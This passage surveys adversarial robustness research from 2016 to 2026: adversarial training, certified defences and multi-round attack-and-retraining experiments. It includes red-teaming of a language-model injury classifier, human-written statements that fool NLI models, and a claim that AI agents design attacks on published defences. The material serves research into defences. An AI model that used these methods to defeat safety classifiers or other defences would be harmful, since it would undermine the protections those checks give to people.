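Even with these reservations, the 2020 claim no longer holds in general. By mid-2025, agents could design working attacks on more than a third of real defences, and in March of that year an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 published ones.

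## 2017 to 2026: training on worst-case inputs, and certified distances

Of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues tested, the two that held up both used adversarial training. Training on attacked inputs moves the decision boundary instead of hiding the gradients an attacker would use to find it. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective defence without a formal guarantee. Other researchers have tried to prove that no change to an input within a certain distance can alter the classifier's answer.

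### Minimising the worst loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula:

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* is an image with correct label *y*, *L* is the loss, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change in *S* that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing a network that keeps even that loss small. In game-theory terms, the defender is a leader who prepares for the worst reply. Ordinary training is the special case where *S* contains only "no change".

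Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This is the attack with many small sign steps that Kurakin and colleagues had used, plus a random start. For CIFAR-10, the attack on each training image went as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move each pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
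3. If a pixel value is now more than 8 levels from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the random start moves it to 103. As long as brightening the pixel raises the loss, the attack moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If changes to other pixels later reverse the sign of the derivative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106.

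The defender then makes the outer update. Keeping the altered images fixed and using their correct labels, the defender computes how the loss depends on the network's parameters and adjusts them slightly to lower it. The defender then repeats the attack and the update on the next batch of images. When an image comes up again, the network has changed, so the attack restarts from a new random point.

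The worst change depends on the parameters, so this update might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem implies that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

A defender could instead attack a finished network once, add the resulting images to the training data and retrain. This takes much less computation, but it trains the network against only those attack images. The boundary can move just far enough to classify them correctly while staying close to the original images in other directions, and the fixed attack images don't show where the new boundary is weak. Adversarial training recalculates the attack after every update, so it keeps finding the current network's weak points. However, it uses the same attack method and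 budget throughout, unlike retraining in separate rounds against new attackers.

### Why one step is not enough

An attack with one large step, like the fast gradient sign method, would make training several times faster, but the network can learn to resist only that one step. Suppose the loss around an image rises as a pixel gets brighter, peaks at a change of 4 levels and is low again at 8. The one-step attack tests only the change of 8 levels, so the image seems safe, but an attack with steps of 2 levels finds the peak.

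Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce. The networks did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness against projected gradient descent. With a small enough budget, the loss is nearly linear and one-step training works reasonably well.

To test whether projected gradient descent also misses inputs with much higher loss, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the losses there were nearly equal. The paper conjectures that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands this one should withstand the others. The experiment can't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss, but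 it suggests that gradient attacks would have trouble finding one.

The network also has to be large enough, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Some small networks trained on strong attacks learned to give the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from ordinary images.

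Their larger CIFAR-10 network gave these results with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, calculated on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step run of the training attack to 89.3% when the attack took 100 steps and tried 20 random starts. Testing only with the training attack would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points.

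### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists a network from the 2017 work at 44.04% robust accuracy, close to the original figure. The table compares it with later entries on the leaderboard as of April 2026.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry with no extra or synthetic images, 2024 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
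| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic images from a better generator, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images and a larger network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and much of the improvement came from adding images made by image generators. This fits the explanation that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same type of network on different mixtures of original and synthetic images. With only the original images, it was 56.9% accurate under a 40-step attack. With nine synthetic images for every original one, it reached 73.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%.

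The network in the table's last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas to predict the loss. With perfect synthetic images, one of these is

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects *E*. Lower-quality synthetic images raise both *B* and *E*, so a defender can't fully compensate by generating more images.

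The formulas suggested that the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Increasing both network size and the amount of data then produced the 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power defenders use. They put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own best network took just over 10²¹. An extrapolation across almost nine powers of ten could be badly wrong, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method, but it makes scaling up the current method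 look hopeless.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported an only slightly higher robust accuracy of 74.97%, with 95.76% ordinary accuracy. Their network was a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another. RobustBench does not list this network and has no CIFAR-10 entries at this budget from after 2024. The 74.97% was measured with AutoAttack, the standard minimum test, so a tailored attack might lower it.

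### Images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy would level off at 90% because some altered images no longer match their labels. They asked three people and GPT-4 to name the object in each of the 2,629 altered test images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They counted an image as valid if one person recognized the labelled object with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters chose the right label. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid.

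Some of these images show no clear object. In 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image recognizable as an object of another class. If the people were right on every image that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The close match is suggestive, but all three people were members of the research team. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Excluding them could only have raised it, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. The network still misclassified 1,902 images in which people could recognize the object, so invalid images account for little more than a quarter of its errors.

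The finding also suggests that the budget may be too large. If a change of 8/255 to an image of a horse can make people see a different animal, a classifier that still labels the image "horse" is arguably wrong. Training cannot remove this conflict, because the classes overlap within the budget.

### What the training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Substitutes that take less computing protect less. Khan and colleagues penalized a network whenever random noise in the input changed its internal representation too much. Their best combination kept about 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.2, while the adversarially trained network of 2017 had kept 89.3% with a larger budget of 0.3.

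Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. A fall from 96% to 88.4%, for example, nearly triples the number of errors, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare. The 2024 record holder scores 93.68%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Its accuracy is close to the 94.78% of the undefended network in the table, but that network is much smaller.

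The loss in accuracy is larger when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it averaged 14.0 points among networks that Bunzel could match to exactly the same design. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

### Changes the defender did not train for

Adversarial training protects against the changes in *S*, but the protection may not extend far beyond them. The 2017 digit network was accurate up to its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just past that limit.

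Training against one kind of change can make a classifier easier to fool with another. Suppose a defender can either rely on a single feature that averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, or add up 100 features that average 0.3 and −0.3. An attacker who may change every feature by the same amount has to change the single feature by 1, but the 100 features by only 0.3 each. If the limit is instead on straight-line distance, the attacker needs 1 unit against the single feature and 0.3 × √100 = 3 units against the hundred. A defender who trains against changes of up to 0.5 per feature will choose the single feature, although relying on it makes the classifier easier to fool by straight-line distance.

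Experimental results are mixed. When Mądry and colleagues tested their digit network with L2 changes, it stayed fairly accurate even when the changes were large enough to confuse people. But they used only projected gradient descent to find the changes, so a different attack might have found smaller ones that fooled the network. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing tool, tests ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity changes under three distance measures, and argues that using several measures exposes failures that a single one would miss.

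Many realistic changes don't fit any of these measures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images but kept their brightness. Image networks' accuracy fell below 10%, no better than guessing. Such a shift can change most pixels by far more than 8 levels while leaving a truck recognisable. A defender can add colour shifts to *S* and train against them too, but only if they anticipate them.

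### A distance that no attack can beat

Adversarial training may work well in tests and still fail against a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Their method builds a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier would output most often if it were run on endless copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added.

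Suppose the base classifier gives the most common class with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B. Then no change shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16 in L2 distance.

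The proof bounds how much damage a change to the input could do. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Before the move, 99% of the cloud lies on the right side of the base classifier's boundary. Of all the boundaries that fit this description, a flat one at right angles to the move leaves the most copies on the wrong side as the cloud moves. With that boundary, the share on the right side falls to 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and 50% after a move of 1.16. Any other boundary leaves at least as many copies on the right side, so no move shorter than 1.16 can change the most common answer. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it works even for networks too large to analyse directly.

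In practice the defender can't compute the probabilities and has to estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. If 99,000 of those 100,000 copies are assigned to that class, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.145. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the counts for the top two classes were too close.

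### What a certificate promises

Within the radius, the guarantee holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and has unlimited computing power. But it covers only the smoothed classifier's answer to one input, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size.

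An attacker can also exploit the sampling by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, which can make the classifier decline to answer, even within the certified radius. That may be enough for someone who only wants to disrupt a service.

The distance is also small when an attacker may change every pixel. A straight-line radius of 1.16 allows changes of about 5 levels to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values, so the same radius allows only about three quarters of a level each. The certificate also does not cover rotating the picture or shifting its colours, unless the total change stays within the radius.

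### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognize. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, to clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. The table gives certified accuracy at different radii.

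| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote proves only that the probability is above about 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to 3.2 times σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.8, so the defender can't certify a radius of 1.0 for any image.

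On ImageNet, the same approach with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% in 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) applied adversarial training to the classifier that follows the diffusion model, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

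Sun and colleagues also tried choosing the noise level separately for each image. Because an attacker might alter that choice by slightly changing the image, Sun's team used a second smoothed network to certify the choice too, and took the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet this certified 48.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. The fixed level of 0.5 did better at 1.0 but certified nothing at 2.0. Choosing the level for each image therefore helps a defender who needs some protection at both distances, though it does worse than the best fixed level at either one.

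### Certificates without sampling

Another kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the classifier's score can change. If moving the input by one unit cannot change the score by more than *K*, an input with a score of 10 must be at least 10/*K* from the boundary. For the two-feature spam filter, *K* is 5, which gives the same distance of 2 as before. This certificate has no chance of error and needs no noisy copies.

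For a neural network, the defender can get a safe value of *K* by multiplying the limits for each layer, but the product is often far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a *K* of 1,024, even if no real input comes close to that. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building the network from operations that never increase distances, so *K* is 1 however many layers there are. Their best CIFAR-10 network is 92.7% accurate on unaltered images, with a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. But on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, their certified accuracy is 22.4%, less than half of what smoothing achieves.

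These networks also needed extra data. As Hu and colleagues made them larger without it, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. Adding synthetic images to one network's training set raised its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a distance of 0.14.

Certificates for the L-infinity budget of 8/255 have been harder to obtain. RobustBench includes a network from 2020 with a provable accuracy of 32.24% at that budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as the adversarially trained network of 2017.

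## 2016 to 2026: experiments with many rounds of attack and retraining

Adversarial training uses the same attack at every step, but real attackers can change their methods between rounds. The convergence guarantees don't cover neural networks or attackers who do this, so several teams have tested repeated attack and retraining in experiments of three to 80 rounds.

### Inputs near the boundary as training data

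A simple example shows why one might expect retraining to work. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether a number between 0 and 1 is above some threshold, and the defender wants to locate that threshold to within 0.001. If the defender can choose which inputs to label, they can use binary search, as the spammer did against a linear filter, and ten labels narrow the range to 1/1,024. If the inputs arrive at random, only the closest one on each side of the threshold helps locate it, and the defender needs roughly 1,000 labels before those two are typically within 0.001 of it.

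Researchers call this kind of selection active learning. Attackers do much of this selection for the defender, because an adversarial example usually lies near the current boundary and on the wrong side of it. Its correct label therefore marks a place where the boundary has to move. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) note in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that active learning picks from an existing supply of unlabelled inputs, while an attacker makes new ones.

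The saving doesn't carry over to many dimensions. On a line, each label rules out half of the remaining positions for the boundary. With two features the boundary is a curve, and a label in one place may give no information about the curve elsewhere. If the boundary can bend independently in each tenth of a feature's range, the defender has to run the ten-label search separately in ten strips, which takes 100 labels. With ten features there are a billion strips, and the search takes ten billion labels. A correction that fixes every error in a cell spanning a tenth of each feature's range covers a tenth of the line, a hundredth of the square and one ten-billionth of the ten-dimensional space.

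Few classifiers are that flexible. A linear filter with ten features has only about ten numbers to learn, so correcting one message shifts the entire boundary. Neural networks fall in between, and researchers can only find out by experiment how much of the boundary each correction moves.

### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, studied a very simple procedure:

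1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Run a chosen attack on every malicious example in that data.
3. Add the resulting inputs to the training set, labelled as malicious, unless they are already there.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 until the attack produces nothing new.

If the attack can produce only finitely many inputs, the cycle of attack and retraining must eventually stop. The experiments that stopped did so after 5 to 20 rounds.

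When retraining stops, every input that the attack produces against the final classifier is already in the training set. The classifier's loss on that set includes its loss on those inputs, which guarantees the defender that the loss under attack can't be higher than the loss on the whole set. For example, if the final filter misclassifies only three inputs in the enlarged set, the attack can get at most three of the original malicious messages past it.

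The guarantee covers only the messages in the training data and the attack used in step 2, and it doesn't ensure that the loss will be small. It holds only if the defender keeps every added input, so it no longer applies if the defender later removes some to restore the balance between malicious and legitimate examples. The main weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that finding the best disguise is often computationally intractable. The defender therefore has to use an approximate attack, and a real attacker may search better. Their attack changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. They prove a looser version of the guarantee that accounts for how often this search misses the best disguise.

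The experiments used spam from the Enron email collection, with 2,000 features, and handwritten digits. Retraining made three kinds of classifier almost insensitive to the attack, with no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. On a smaller problem with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as a method that solves for the best defence directly but can't handle many more features.

In one experiment, volunteers rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. Li and colleagues later retrained a filter against a computer model of the volunteers' behaviour, and the new filter caught more of the volunteers' messages. The volunteers had been much less effective than the calculated attacks, which suggests that such attacks can overstate the danger. But the volunteers had written their messages for the earlier filter and had no chance to adapt them to the retrained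 one.

### Eighty rounds with a short memory

*Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) reports 80 rounds of attack and retraining on handwritten digits. In each round, the attacker applied the fast gradient sign method to the current network, and the defender retrained on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and newly altered ones, without keeping altered digits from earlier rounds. The table gives the share of test digits that each network got wrong when the attacker could change every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range.

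| Network | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | New attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| After 1 round | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| After 2 rounds | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| After 80 rounds | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |

Each retraining almost eliminated the attack it was meant to stop. But the second retraining also undid the first, so the original attack again fooled the network on 90.4% of digits. The spam filter in the 2004 simulation cycled for a similar reason.

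By the 80th round these swings had become much smaller, and the error rate on unaltered digits had fallen from 2.6% to 0.7%. With twice the budget, however, the first attack still fooled the 80th network on 68.8% of digits, while a new attack calculated for that network fooled it on only 3.1%. An attack calculated for the network should do at least as well as an old one, so the low figure means only that the fast method had stopped finding adversarial examples.

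Hamm and Mehra confirmed this with a different kind of attack, a small neural network trained to alter digits so that the classifier would get them wrong. It fooled the 80th classifier on every test digit within the original budget of a tenth of the range. They also tried to anticipate the attacker's reply by penalizing the classifier when small changes to an image would sharply raise its loss. This defence did better than 80 rounds of retraining against the fast method, but the attack network still fooled the classifier on 95.6% of digits.

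Training against attack networks from the start worked better on digits. The resulting classifier got 1.0% of digits wrong under a new attack network and 10.9% under the fast method, which it had never trained against. But on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks remained very effective against classifiers trained this way.

### An attacker who can draw any digit

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) removed the perturbation budget by creating new images instead of altering existing ones. Their attack uses a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into an image of a requested digit. The generator was first trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The researchers then tuned the generator further to produce images that look real but that the classifier gets wrong. For example,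 when asked for a 7, it should draw a readable 7 that the classifier labels as another digit.

In each round, the researchers first reset the generator to its original state and tuned it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They then added 80,000 of the generator's drawings to a pool that kept the drawings from every earlier round, and trained the classifier on the whole pool until it was nearly 100% accurate.

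In the first few rounds, the tuned generator learned to fool the classifier with more than 80% of its drawings. Thirty rounds later, when the pool would have held over two million drawings, tuning still succeeded in the same way. The classifier may well have learned to handle every earlier kind of drawing, but the generator found new kinds within the same 5,000 steps. Dunn and colleagues think a generator with this much freedom is unlikely to run out of new kinds.

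They also retrained the classifier against an earlier method that searches for adversarial drawings without tuning the generator. Retraining quickly defeated that attack. The newer attack kept working because its generator could adapt to each new classifier. The ability to produce images far from any real digit doesn't by itself explain the difference, since both methods have it.

Some drawings that counted as classifier errors may simply have been bad drawings. In a separate test against another classifier, people agreed with the intended digit for about 80% of the drawings. If the same was true here, the pool contained some wrong labels.

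### Sentences written to fool a model

With text, researchers have often used people as the attackers. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a short passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid writers received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, was correct, but the model labelled it "neither".

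Writers saw the model's answer after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. The third round also used passages from news, fiction and other sources. The table includes only its Wikipedia passages so that the results are comparable with those of the first two rounds.

| Round | Model under attack | Statements that were confirmed failures | Average attempts per passage | Average time per confirmed failure |
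|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

Most of the improvement came between the first two rounds. But the researchers also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger language model, and raised the maximum number of attempts from five to ten, so retraining doesn't explain all of the improvement. Between the second and third rounds, the type of model stayed the same. Failures became slightly rarer, but writers took about as long to find one.

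Nie and colleagues set aside some failures from each round as test questions and trained BERT on progressively more of the remaining data. Guessing would score 33%. One model scored zero on the first test set because that set contains only statements it had gotten wrong.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
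| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Unlike the digit classifier, BERT kept its gains on the first round's failures, which were still in its training data. However, training on the first two rounds raised its accuracy on the third round's failures only to the level of guessing, perhaps partly because many third-round passages came from unfamiliar sources.

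### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what would happen after many more rounds. To keep this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, so that a model could improve quickly. They collected 20 rounds of 550 statements in each of three ways:

- Writers worked without a model.
- Writers tried to fool a model that never changed.
- Writers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far.

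They then trained the same type of model on each collection and tested it on nearly 1,000 difficult statements that researchers had written without reference to any model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements gave the best results. By the 20th round the order had reversed, and the model trained on statements aimed at the changing model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

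The early rounds are evidence against the claim that inputs near the decision boundary are always the most informative. If they were, they should have helped most when labels were scarce. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from. Over time, the writers facing the changing model produced longer and more complex sentences, while the other two groups' sentences stayed about as complex as before. The share of statements that fooled the changing model fell from round to round.

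The statements aimed at the changing model cost about twice as much to collect, but a few of them were still more useful than many ordinary ones. They also helped a newer type of model, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary statements, so they didn't just reflect the quirks of the model they were meant to fool.

The benefit didn't extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside collections, all three models did about as well as the model they started from. Even on the ten passages, the best model was still almost nine percentage points behind people after some 700 examples per passage.

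### Twice as long to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much work an attacker has to do to fool a classifier. Their classifier screens a language model's suggestions for the next line of a story, to block any that describe a character being injured. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team had originally hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced such a sentence.

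They began with 166,210 labelled examples and ran three rounds, each with a different attack:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier successes, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. For the comparison, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

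| Classifier | Average time to find a failure by hand | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After the three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Contractors didn't know which classifier they were attacking. The 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes), but the doubling with the tool is well established.

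Random testing did not show this improvement. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a random test set. Both missed so few because they were strict enough to also block about a quarter of harmless sentences, which matters little when the language model can propose another.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the failures found in the others. Later classifiers caught more of the examples aimed at earlier ones, so there was no sign of cycling. Examples aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining had apparently removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones, and the remaining failures had been there from the beginning.

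Those failures also seemed milder, based on one researcher's ratings. The worst of ten sampled from the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten from the final classifier only hinted that someone's father had already died. When members of the team attacked the classifier themselves, they found blatant injuries that the contractors had missed, partly because they used different tricks. The 26 minutes therefore measures how long these contractors needed, and is weaker evidence of how long a more skilled attacker would need.

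### A Go program that kept losing to new attackers

Go programs choose moves and are not classifiers, but they have undergone one of the most thorough tests of repeated retraining. Researchers had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman program, in 97% of games. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo then failed to defend. The attacker was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

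The developer of the Go program KataGo began training it on adversarial positions in December 2022, and the program learned to stop the original attacker. Researchers then adjusted the attacker, and the developer added more positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a May 2024 version of KataGo still lost 56% of games to a newly adjusted attacker, even when it examined 65,536 positions before each move.

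They also ran nine rounds of attack and retraining of their own. In each, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then continued training against the improved program. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Both sides could usually beat opponents from all earlier rounds, so this contest didn't cycle either.

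New attackers did much better.

| Attacker | Positions the final program examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the previous rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained separately from an early version | 512 | 81% |
| Trained separately from an early version | 4,096 | 4% |

The second attacker had never played against the intermediate versions of the program, so it can't have succeeded by following the program's development. It used a different form of the same ring. People see little difference between these forms and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each one almost separately. The rounds of retraining still had some effect. The original attacker could beat the undefended program when the program examined 4,096 positions, while the new attacker could hardly ever beat the retrained program at that setting.

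Tseng and colleagues stress that the new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, but nearly all of the program's computing had gone into learning Go rather than resisting attacks. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The researchers conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks. They were limited by the computing needed to produce those attacks.

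### Four rounds with network traffic

In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) studied classifiers that a censor might use to recognize a blocked application from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The attacker, someone evading censorship, pads and delays packets so that the classifier mistakes the connection for a particular allowed application. Both sides retrained from scratch in every round, and the classifier's training data included disguised traffic only from the latest round.

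| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises that succeeded | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |

Each drop in the success rate was a little more than half the size of the one before. If that continued, the rate would level off near 40%, though four rounds are too few to be confident. Two rival attacks fell from around 60% to about 17%, so the outcome depended heavily on how inventive the attacker was. These figures come from an offline setting in which the attacker sees all 30 packets before altering any. An attacker who had to alter each packet as it was sent succeeded only 33.2% of the time on average, even against a classifier that had not been retrained.

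When the attacker could alter only the first 30 packets, having the classifier wait for 50 packets before classifying reduced the attack's success rate to 43.6%. This reduction was as large as the one from four rounds of retraining, and accuracy on ordinary traffic did not fall.

### Resisting old attacks and raising the price of new ones

The experiments differ in so many ways that their headline numbers can't be compared directly.

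| Experiment | What the attacker could do | Old attacks kept in training | Attacker in each round | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Alter features at a price | All | Same calculation, repeated | Accuracy under that attack |
| Hamm and Mehra | Change pixels within a budget | None | Same calculation, repeated | Errors under old and new attacks |
| Dunn and colleagues | Draw any digit | All | Reset, then tuned | Success of new attacks |
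| Nie and colleagues | Write any statement about a passage | All | People | Failure rate, attempts and time |
| Wallace and colleagues | Write any statement about ten passages | All | People | Accuracy on separate questions |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Write any story text | All | People, with new methods | Time per failure |
| Tseng and colleagues | Play any legal move | All | Continued, plus a separate one | Games won |
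| Wu and colleagues | Pad and delay 30 packets | Latest round only | Trained from scratch | Success of new attacks |

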